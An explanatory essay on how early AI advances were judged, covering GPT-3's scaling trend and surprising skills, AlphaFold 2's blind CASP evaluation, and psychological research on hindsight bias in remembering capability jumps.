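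Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of GPT-3's particular skills. Gwern asked in his essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered "Not that I know of." People who later said they had expected GPT-3 may have predicted its error correctly without knowing that it would learn to unscramble words.

### Predictable error and unpredictable skills

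The error in question is called the loss. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. For the GPT-3 family, the trend was approximately

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times as much computing would reduce the loss by about 10 percent, and a thousand times as much would reduce it to 1.24. A developer can work this out before spending any money, but the formula does not tell anyone what a model with a loss of 1.24 will be able to do.

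*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about this contrast. Its best-known example is adding two three-digit numbers. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8 percent right and the full model 80 percent, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 before moving to Anthropic, compared this to the weather, where a particular day is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

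A large change in ability can produce a small change in loss (the model's prediction error) because each skill affects only a little of the text. Gwern gives the example of a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random. Any reader would notice the mistakes, but always choosing correctly would reduce the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

The way researchers score a test can also make progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-3 got credit for a sum only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get a four-digit answer completely right about 6 percent of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95 percent, it will get about 81 percent of those answers right. Anyone who saw only the final scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

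dxu and nostalgebraist had argued about exactly this in 2020. dxu listed eight tests on which the scores seemed to stay flat and then take off as the models grew, and suggested that other weak results might improve just as suddenly in a larger model. nostalgebraist went back to the graphs, at first half convinced, and decided that most of the jumps were noise. The arithmetic results are too large to be noise. For some of the other tests his caution was reasonable, because a single high point at the end of a bumpy line is weak evidence of a trend break.

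OpenAI's tests at GPT-3's release in 2020 showed some of its abilities but could not rule out others, some of which nobody had thought to look for. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes how researchers later discovered that large language models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps, or even if the prompt just adds "Let's think step by step". Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss almost any subject.

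### Was GPT-3 a first step?

The press called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gave this as an example of the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used for the belief that any improvement in a computer program is progress towards human-like intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify common sense as the obstacle that people keep overlooking.

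Later progress affects the analogy's two points differently. The first is that GPT-3's scores in 2020 did not show that larger models would reach general intelligence, just as a monkey's height above the ground does not show whether climbing leads to the moon. No later result can make the inference from those scores valid. Anyone who drew it was also assuming that the gains would continue and would extend to the abilities that were still missing.

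So far, the evidence is against the tree comparison's other suggestion, that the method will stop producing gains, because later models have improved well beyond GPT-3. GPT-3 solved none of the programming exercises in HumanEval, while GPT-5 solved nearly all of them. METR's time horizon also grew many times over from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Commentators later used the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a unit for judging GPT-5.

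This does not prove that size alone was enough. Developers also trained the later models to follow instructions and reason in steps, so a critic can say that they had to do more than make the models larger. Mitchell also warned that a model may pass a test named after a human ability by exploiting patterns in the questions, which makes common sense hard to test with benchmarks. She did not predict that language models would stop improving. In 2021 she wrote, accurately, that researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data would suffice.

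### How the verdict changed

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote in May 2022, describes how researchers' views of the GPT-3 paper changed. At first most of them found it disappointing and scoffed at the waste. Half a year later it had won a Best Paper award, and they said they had predicted it all along. By 2022 they thought the finding that larger models give better results was too obvious to be interesting. Gwern had argued for the winning side and names none of these researchers, so the account is partisan. But the award is a matter of record, and the exchange with dxu shows that people were already arguing in 2020 about who had expected what.

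nostalgebraist reviewed his own post later and still endorsed most of it, including the complaint that OpenAI had spent the paper reproducing old results with a new technique. He withdrew his description of it as about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. He also admitted that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 through prompts had "blindsided" him, because he had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. He had understood the benchmark tables well. His mistake was about what people would do with the model, which the tables could not have told him.

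In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled the paper as a turning point. Around 2011, he said, AI was limited mainly by a lack of better ideas, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as powerful. The GPT-3 paper made him realise that there was now a system that would get better at many practical tasks simply by being made bigger. Because he said this four years later, when the outcome was known, it is better evidence of the paper's standing in 2024 than of his opinion in 2020.

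By then ChatGPT had also changed how people saw GPT-3. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and it made language models familiar to the public. Six months earlier, Gwern had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let ordinary users use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. In his account, ChatGPT was a somewhat improved InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page, and nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be.

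In the 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues tested a model that only continued text. It had neither the extra training nor the web page, and they left fine-tuning to future work. A careful reader could have learned from the paper that larger models would probably predict text better, but not that many people would soon be talking to one. Gwern himself thinks the public might not have taken notice until GPT-4, or until another company released a model with a more appealing personality.

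## AlphaFold 2 (2020): a breakthrough recognised on the day

On 30 November 2020, while researchers were still arguing about GPT-3, the organisers of a scientific contest announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Most specialists agreed within days, including some whose own research it had made obsolete. Their verdict on the science has held up, but the hopes for medicine that the press reported that week are much harder to check, even in 2026.

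A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from genes, but measuring a single protein's shape can take years. In its announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind counted 180 million known sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures. When Christian Anfinsen accepted the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he proposed that the sequence alone should determine the shape. If so, a computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence, but a typical protein has an estimated 10^300 possible shapes, too many to try them all.

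The most useful shortcut was to compare the slightly different versions of a protein found in related species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers learned to extract this information reliably from about 2010. AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's 2018 system, used it to predict the distances between amino acids, and a separate step then built a shape to fit them. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that goes from the sequences to the finished shape, so training could use errors in the shape to adjust every stage of the network.

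### A contest with hidden answers

People had claimed to have solved the problem before. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, recalls such claims from Johns Hopkins University in the 1990s. Methods that looked good in published papers tended to fail when other scientists tried them on other proteins. Lupas and colleagues add that some successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure.

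John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994 to measure progress honestly. Every two years, laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure, or are about to, give CASP the amino acid sequence and keep the structure unpublished. Competing groups usually have three weeks to send in predictions. Independent assessors, who know each group only by a number, compare these with the measured structures. In the 2020 round, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' report, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

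CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4.

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and an atom is one or two ångströms wide.) A prediction scores 78 if it has 50 percent of the atoms within 1 ångström, 75 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and 97 percent within 8.

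A random prediction scores about 20, and one with the right overall shape scores about 50. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct too. Moult treats about 90 as the level at which a prediction is competitive with a laboratory measurement, since measurements also contain errors. Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, put that level at 95.

### What AlphaFold 2 scored

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones, which had no detectable relatives among known structures. About two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90, and other groups beat it on only four targets. DeepMind's John Jumper said AlphaFold 2 was 25 points ahead of the next group on the hardest proteins (*DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*, MIT Technology Review, 2020). In 2018 the lead had been about six points.

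| Year | Best scores on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | About 20, no better than chance |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | Just over 60, with AlphaFold 1 the leading entry |
| 2020 | 87 for AlphaFold 2, about 62 for the next group |

(The figures before 2020 are approximate and combine the best predictions from all groups.)

AlphaFold 2's result was a clear break from the long-term trend. The best scores on hard proteins had risen by some 20 points in 22 years, and overall progress had almost stopped between 2002 and 2016. The result looks less exceptional when compared with 2018, because scores had just gained 20 points in two years and then gained about 25 in the next two. But the usefulness of a gain depends on where it falls on the scale, and going from 62 to 87 turns a prediction with roughly the right overall shape into one that is correct in most details.

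Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who had built a competing system, extrapolated from 2018 in this way. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he recalls hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved and guessing that its median score was about 80. The actual score was 92.4, which astonished him.

His surprise is unusually well documented. In 2018 he had written that the median would reach between 70 and 90 by 2022. He had also expected that most predictions wouldn't pass 90 until the late 2020s, but he hadn't published that forecast, so the only evidence for it is his memory. When people on Twitter credited him with foreseeing the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

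AlQuraishi also rejected some people's description of the result as the "ImageNet moment" for proteins, a reference to the 2012 contest in which deep learning first clearly beat older methods at recognising images. He thought the 2012 result was incremental by comparison. A better analogy, he wrote, would be a system in 2012 that recognised images as accurately as the systems of 2020.

The rest of the field had also improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that automatic prediction servers in 2020 did about as well as the best groups of 2018, including AlphaFold 1. It would still have been a good year without AlphaFold 2, but nobody would have called the problem solved.

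### Why experts could judge it so quickly

Before anyone saw AlphaFold 2's predictions, biologists had agreed on the problem and on what would count as a good answer. Scores going back to 1994 already showed how hard the problem had been. The competitors could not see the answers, and the assessors did not work for DeepMind.

Keeping the answers hidden mattered most when the predictions looked too good. In August 2020 the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, and one of them, Nick Grishin, said that this group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow. Andrei Lupas proposed another test. His laboratory had been trying without success for almost ten years to work out the structure of a membrane protein from X-ray data. Nobody had the structure, so group 427 could not have looked it up. Starting from the group's prediction, his team worked out the structure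 in half an hour. Other groups' predictions were roughly the right shape but contained too many errors to help.

The anonymity was imperfect. Lupas said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that he and most others had guessed who group 427 was. This probably did little harm, because the GDT score depends on measured distances and leaves little room for an assessor's opinion.

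AlQuraishi looked for other ways the result could be misleading. He wondered whether the proteins had been unusually easy that year, but the organisers had found them harder than in the previous few rounds. He also worried that a high median could hide many bad predictions, but only five of the 93 scored below 70. Three of those five proteins belonged to larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 was not designed to predict. Laboratories had measured the other two with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is often used for floppy proteins.

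A company that announces its own benchmark results usually gives outsiders much less evidence. It chooses which tests to report, how to run them and which models to compare with. Some of the test questions may also have been in the model's training data, as they were with GPT-3. The results may well be right, but outsiders have to repeat the tests to find out, and they may still disagree about what the scores mean, as nostalgebraist and Gwern did over GPT-3.

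CASP tested only AlphaFold 2's predictions, so in December 2020 experts knew that it worked but didn't know exactly how. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's presentation "barely resembled a methods talk" and left him guessing about important steps. DeepMind published a full description in *Nature* the following year.

### What "solved" meant

Moult said that "in some sense the problem is solved". In CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), his fellow organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". Many headlines dropped these qualifications. Some scientists were just as unrestrained. Lupas told Scientific American that AlphaFold would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything".

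Most of the objections concerned what AlphaFold 2 had not attempted. It predicted one fixed shape, but proteins move and respond to their surroundings. It also did not explain how a chain folds, which is what many biologists mean by "the protein folding problem". Most proteins work with others in complexes, and CASP's assessors found little progress in predicting those. A column in Chemistry World made a further objection in its title, *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function*.

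Another reason for scepticism is that a third of the predictions scored below 90, and a biologist who doesn't know the true structure can't check which ones. AlphaFold 2 partly addresses this by estimating how reliable each part of its prediction is.

AlQuraishi accepted most of these limits and still called the result a solution. He distinguished scientific problems, where nobody knows whether there is a route to the answer or how long it will take to find, from engineering problems, where specialists know which pieces they need even if assembling them takes years. He thought AlphaFold 2 had moved structure prediction from the first kind to the second, and that complexes would follow. He made an exception for the folding process, which he thought could take 5 years or 100 to work out. His definition of "solved" is generous, but it includes a prediction about what would come next.

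Later work has mostly supported him. In May 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with molecules such as DNA and RNA. But the feature *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* quotes the structural biologist Paul Adams as saying that AlphaFold "changed everything and nothing", and notes that these systems still cannot simulate how proteins change over time or behave inside cells.

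Some of AlphaFold 2's apparent failures may also have been errors in the measurements. It scored badly on structures determined by NMR, and in 2020 nobody could be sure whether the predictions or the measurements were at fault. Nielsen cites a 2022 study of 904 human proteins, co-written by a pioneer of using NMR to determine protein structures, which concluded that AlphaFold's predictions are usually more accurate than the NMR structures.

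### Effects on research and on medicine

In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. Its database grew to about 215 million structures, more than a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured in fifty years. Several biologists told Nielsen that nobody would accept a prediction as true on its own, but that it is a very helpful starting point and can save months of work. Other laboratories have used predictions as Lupas did, to make sense of difficult X-ray data.

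AlphaFold's tens of thousands of citations show how widely scientists use it, though not how much time it saves them or how many of their discoveries depended on it. In 2024 Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, whom the committee honoured for designing new proteins. AlQuraishi had suggested in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 might win a Nobel Prize.

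AlphaFold 2's benefit to patients was less certain. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2020) suggested that AlphaFold could cut years and hundreds of millions of dollars from the development of a drug. AlQuraishi expected little effect in the short term, because a protein's structure helps only at an early stage and most of the cost comes later. Chemists also usually need the structure of the protein with the drug attached, often accurate to within less than an ångström. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins on their own, and its error over all atoms was more than 2.1 ångströms for half of them.

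Writers on drug discovery tend to agree with him. Mullard (2022), in *What does AlphaFold mean for drug discovery?*, called the implications "more incremental", at least for the time being. In *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, published in Chemistry World, the chemist Derek Lowe wrote that a missing structure very rarely determines the speed of a drug project. Henderson, in *AlphaFold in drug discovery*, considers AlphaFold the most significant tool in structural biology in a generation, but is much less sure that it has changed drug discovery as much.

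A made-up example shows why the two effects can differ so much. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, including one year to find the structure of the target protein. If AlphaFold eliminates that year, development takes eleven years. If nine out of ten candidates fail in clinical trials because they are unsafe or don't work, knowing the structure sooner will not by itself change that failure rate.

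The optimists have a better argument than speed, which is that predicting unknown protein structures could lead to drugs that nobody would otherwise have tried to make. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist, pointed out in 2020 that scientists knew the structures of only a quarter of the roughly 20,000 human proteins. But a project that started from an AlphaFold structure in 2021 could easily still be in clinical trials in 2026, so it is too early to judge the argument by counting approved drugs.

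### Later "AlphaFold moments"

The four conditions are useful for checking claims that another science has had its AlphaFold moment. GNoME, DeepMind's work on new materials, met few of them. Materials scientists had not agreed on what would count as solving their problem, and GNoME's predictions were not entered in a blind contest with a long record of scores. Independent chemists can test the predictions, but not on the day of the announcement, because they have to make each material and then find out whether it is new and useful.

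Isomorphic Labs' drug-discovery model of 2026 comes closer. Predicting how a possible drug attaches to a protein is a well-defined problem, laboratories can measure the answer, and earlier programs provide a baseline. But the model has not had an independent test with hidden answers. Isomorphic's secrecy about the model need not prevent one, since DeepMind sent CASP its predictions without its program, although CASP expects competitors to explain their methods afterwards.

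These conditions help people recognise a breakthrough but do not produce one. CASP tested predictions of protein complexes in 2020 under similar rules, and the assessors could see just as quickly that there had been little progress.

AlQuraishi doubted in 2020 that many other problems would suit DeepMind's approach. He argued that it works best when there is a clear goal that can be scored, machine learning is the main difficulty, and representative data are plentiful. In most of biology, the interesting part is deciding what to ask. Even data on how drugs bind to proteins are scattered, and companies keep much of them private.

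Data may be the hardest of these to supply. Laboratories had spent half a century and billions of dollars measuring the structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from. Language models learn from text in which people have already explained much of the world, but a model built for new scientific research may have only raw measurements. AlphaFold 2's designers made up for some of the missing data by building their knowledge of proteins into the network. For instance, they had it compare related sequences and keep track of every pair of amino acids. Building in such knowledge takes people who understand both the science and machine learning.

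Nielsen reports that the developers of OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, retrained it on 10,000 randomly chosen structures and got results comparable to those of the full version. With only 1,000 structures, it did slightly better than AlphaFold 1. Other sciences may therefore need far fewer measurements than the Protein Data Bank contains. But the OpenFold team already knew which design worked, and the network could draw on huge databases of related protein sequences. A field starting from scratch may have neither advantage.

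Nielsen used to think that messy data would keep AI out of much of science, but by 2023 he had changed his mind. He noted that models trained on one kind of data often improve at another, and relayed a common guess that ChatGPT writes better code because it was also trained on so much ordinary text. If the same is true of scientific measurements, the shortage of data will matter less than AlQuraishi's argument implies.

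## How hindsight bias changes the memory of early capability jumps

Experts could agree about AlphaFold 2 within days partly because CASP had kept scores since 1994. Nobody kept a comparable record of what people expected from GPT-2 and GPT-3, so anyone who uses those models as milestones today relies largely on memory or on accounts written after ChatGPT. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how knowing an outcome affects people's memory of what they expected.

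### Three forms of the bias

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it.

In February 2019, a researcher might have given language models a 20 percent chance of improving greatly as they grew. She might later misremember her estimate as 50 percent. Or she might remember the 20 percent correctly but feel that the outcome was inevitable, given how much text was online and how much computing power was for sale. She might also feel that she would have predicted it if she had thought about it for an afternoon. A dated note would correct her memory of the forecast, but she might still believe the outcome was inevitable, because she could conclude that her forecast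 had been foolish.

Hindsight is sometimes appropriate. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who missed a tumour on an early X-ray that looked normal. A later X-ray that clearly shows the tumour should guide the patient's treatment, but it is unfair evidence against the doctor, who had only the early one. Similarly, everything that has happened since 2019 is relevant to what GPT-2 led to, but whether its critics reasoned badly in February 2019 should be judged only by what they could have known then.

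### What an ending does to a probability

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the classic experiment. He gave 100 students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A fifth read only the account. The others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so most of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

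| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, including ones about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The effect was strongest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand. But only 2.1 percent of people told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent.

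The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who were given no ending rated the importance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the same phenomenon: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

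People who know an outcome may be right to give it a higher probability, because the outcome can teach them something about the situation that produced it. Nobody knows the correct probability of a British victory in 1814. Fischhoff's second experiment avoids this difficulty. He asked people who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, so the correct answer was what people without an ending had said. The estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise concluded that people generally cannot tell how much knowing an outcome has changed their judgement.

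In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied hindsight bias about scientific results, a subject closer to AI. Participants read how scientists had set up an experiment. Some also learned the result, while others only considered the possible results. All of them judged how likely a result was to recur if the scientists repeated the experiment, and those who knew the result were more confident that it would recur. This is a judgement about the future, so the bias can affect what people expect next as well as what they remember.

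Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment and the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of 0.60 for the historical events, which is the difference between the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, divided by the typical spread of the answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more probable than about 73 percent of those who don't. For the scientific results, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives an effect of 0.40 among 608 participants, which corresponds to about 66 percent on the same comparison.

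FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed attempts to reproduce the original finding, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, who concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has "low replicability". A failed attempt can mean that an effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on the bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to business start-ups, so it probably exists. Its size varies with the event and the way researchers ask about it.

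### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

A common way to belittle GPT-3 is to say that anyone could have thought of making GPT-2 bigger. Patent lawyers are familiar with the same problem of hindsight. In the United States, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but the people who decide what was obvious already know the solution.

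In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested how much knowing a solution makes it seem obvious. He described two problems that real inventors had solved. One was how to teach people to pitch a baseball without individual lessons, which was solved by printing the finger positions on the ball. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, which was solved by putting salt in the plastic. Among people who had read only the problem, 24 percent thought a solution to the baseball problem would be obvious, compared with 76 percent of those who had also read the answer. For the lure, the figures were 23 and 59 percent.

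The gap between Mandel's two groups may exaggerate the bias. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) points out that Mandel asked one group whether a solution was obvious and the other whether one particular solution was. He also gave participants only about a page of information, so they may have used the answer as their main clue to how hard the problem was. A difference between two groups also does not show which group is closer to the truth. The jurors in the real baseball case knew the answer and still did not find it obvious.

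Lunney and Johnson then ran their own version, about an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush.

| What the respondents had | Share who found the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 48% |
| The problem and the solution | 70% |
| The problem and four candidate solutions, without being told which one had worked | 38% |
| The same, after trying to think of a solution themselves | 58% |

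The increase from 48 to 70 percent supports Mandel's finding, though his effect was much larger. Adding three failed candidates removed the effect, either because people saw that other paths had existed or because they no longer knew which one had worked. But people who had first tried to solve the problem were again more likely to call the answer obvious. Lunney and Johnson suggest that people without technical knowledge overestimate how hard an invention is, and that working on the problem corrects this. The difference between 38 and 58 percent could also be due to chance, since the last two groups had about 50 people each.

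Researchers in 2019 were less impressed by GPT-2 than laypeople were. Their reaction may have reflected expertise rather than jealousy or, in later retellings, hindsight. Specialists can find a method obvious without foreseeing its results, and few had predicted how far the results would go.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 in retrospect

None of these experiments asked people about AI models, so they can show how memories of GPT-2 and GPT-3 might be wrong, but not how often they are. The errors can go in either direction.

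A capability jump can come to look obvious, which leads people to underrate it. According to Gwern, by 2022 researchers considered GPT-3's main finding, that making a model bigger makes it better, too obvious to be interesting. Roese and Vohs explain that hindsight bias grows when people have a simple causal story, and that even a surprising outcome comes to seem predictable once someone finds a good explanation for it. "They made it bigger and it got better" is a simple explanation, but it leaves out the researchers who wrote in 2020 that enlarging models was not the way forward, and Gwern's own expectation that the gains would have shrunk by GPT-3's size.

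The later success of a line of models can also make people overrate an early one. GPT-2 was bad at translating and summarising, but because it led to GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, it is easy to remember it as an early ChatGPT. People's memory of the evidence may shift too, as it did for Fischhoff's students. The rising LAMBADA scores in the GPT-2 paper now look more important than the Children's Book Test results, where the largest version did no better than the one half its size. A reader in February 2019 had no good reason to trust either result more than the other.

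Each error treats two separate questions as one. How predictable a result was is a poor guide to its importance, since a predictable step may still change a whole field. Similarly, a model's later influence is a poor guide to what it could do when it was released.

It is hard to settle from memory which jump between models was the largest. In August 2025, for example, a user called stavros on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News disputed the view that it was the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He thought the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 was larger, and called the other replies "spectacularly wrong, and biased by hindsight". Before GPT-2, he wrote, language models had seemed like Markov chains (simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it), and after it they seemed to understand him.

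A second user agreed that GPT-1's text was barely distinguishable from a Markov chain's. A third, arugulum, replied that GPT-1 had been impressive because it beat specialised systems across the field when fine-tuned for particular tasks, not because of the text it wrote, but called GPT-2 an "awkward in-between model" whose scores without fine-tuning were "not great at all". A fourth user said that the importance of this work had been clear to practitioners by 2018 at the latest. A fifth replied that it had been clear only that the models were good at language tasks, not that they might lead to something like GPT-4, and admitted underestimating them.

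Any of them may be right, but they were writing six years later, and none of them quoted anything they had written in 2019. The accusation of hindsight bias does not help stavros much, because his own amazement is also a memory. Part of his disagreement with arugulum comes from their choice of baselines. Stavros compared the text that the two models wrote, while arugulum compared GPT-1 with the specialised systems that came before it. Published scores can help with that part because they don't depend on memory.

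### Ten breakthroughs, two remembered

Forgetting most of the cases would lead people to make bad comparisons, even if they remembered the rest perfectly. This selection effect can be large.

In a hypothetical year, ten laboratories each announce a breakthrough, five of them with a spectacular demonstration. Two of those five breakthroughs prove important. The other three fade away, as do the five announced without a spectacular demonstration. Ten years later, people remember only the two successes and have forgotten the three other spectacular demonstrations. When a new model appears with a spectacular demonstration, someone points out that both of that year's great breakthroughs began the same way.

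| | Spectacular demonstration | Proved important | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements people remember | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| All ten announcements | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The demonstration is evidence of importance, because it raises the chance from 20 percent (two in ten) to 40 percent, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems from the remembered cases. If all ten announcements had come with a spectacular demonstration, it would not have been evidence of importance.

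Defenders of a new model rely on selective memory when they answer a critic by saying that experts also dismissed GPT-2. To know how reliable such dismissals are, they would also have to count the systems that experts dismissed and everyone then forgot. Critics can be selective too, by remembering only the announcements that embarrassed the people who made them.

People can also overestimate an advance when they forget less famous models, as when they compare GPT-3 with GPT-2 and forget Turing-NLG. This error can occur whether or not the newer model later succeeds. Evaluators can avoid it by selecting earlier models with a rule that does not depend on fame, such as including every language model that set a record in a given year.

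### Warnings, expertise and alternative outcomes

Instructing people to avoid hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Mandel found that instructions naming the bias and warning jurors against it did not reduce its effect. Fischhoff told people to ignore the outcome, but that barely helped either.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias, even though experts make better forecasts and may remember them more accurately. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which included more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

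A more promising method is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true. These doctors showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some.

For GPT-2, an exercise in imagining other outcomes might start from the paper's numbers. The gain on LAMBADA from each doubling in model size was already shrinking, so it could have kept shrinking until larger models were no longer worth their cost. Or larger models might have kept improving on tests of prediction without ever becoming something people wanted to use. Either outcome would have been consistent with what was known in February 2019.

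Thinking of two or three alternative outcomes works better than thinking of many. In several experiments, people who had to think of ten alternatives became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable, while those who had to think of two became less convinced. Roese and Vohs explain that people find the tenth alternative hard to think of and take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible.

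### Dated documents

Reading what people wrote at the time avoids relying on memory. nostalgebraist's post on GPT-3 shows that an informed reader could find the paper disappointing in 2020, and it is stronger evidence of this than any later recollection. Even careful accounts written afterwards are a poor substitute. Researchers have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, for example.

Hindsight also affects how people read old documents, because they know what happened later. Someone who opens the GPT-2 paper today will notice the sentence about larger models and pass over the limits of the tests, for the same reason that Fischhoff's students changed their minds about the British officers. Authors sometimes revise what they wrote, as Gwern has revised his essay. The documents people still read are also a biased sample, because a post with a correct prediction gets more links than one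 that was wrong and uninteresting. A fairer sample would include every substantial comment on a model from its first week, whether or not it proved right.

A document from the time may also be more cautious than people remember. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) introduced a benchmark of competition problems for talented high-school students and reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size. It said that "if trends continue", the field would need better algorithms, not just larger models, to make substantial progress. It would be easy to misremember this conditional prediction as a flat claim that larger models would never do mathematics.

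### Scored forecasts

A numerical forecast is harder to reinterpret. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach by June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH and MMLU. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, on which random guessing scores 25 percent. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, compared the forecasts with the results.

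| Benchmark | Best score when it was introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters expected progress on both tests but underestimated it. On MATH, they predicted a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was about 43. They had considered a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he believed that most of his colleagues were even more cautious than he was.

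Without these records, a forecaster could have truthfully said in 2022 that she had expected models to get better at mathematics, leaving out the size of the improvement she had expected. The records show how much improvement people expected and how unlikely they thought a larger one was.

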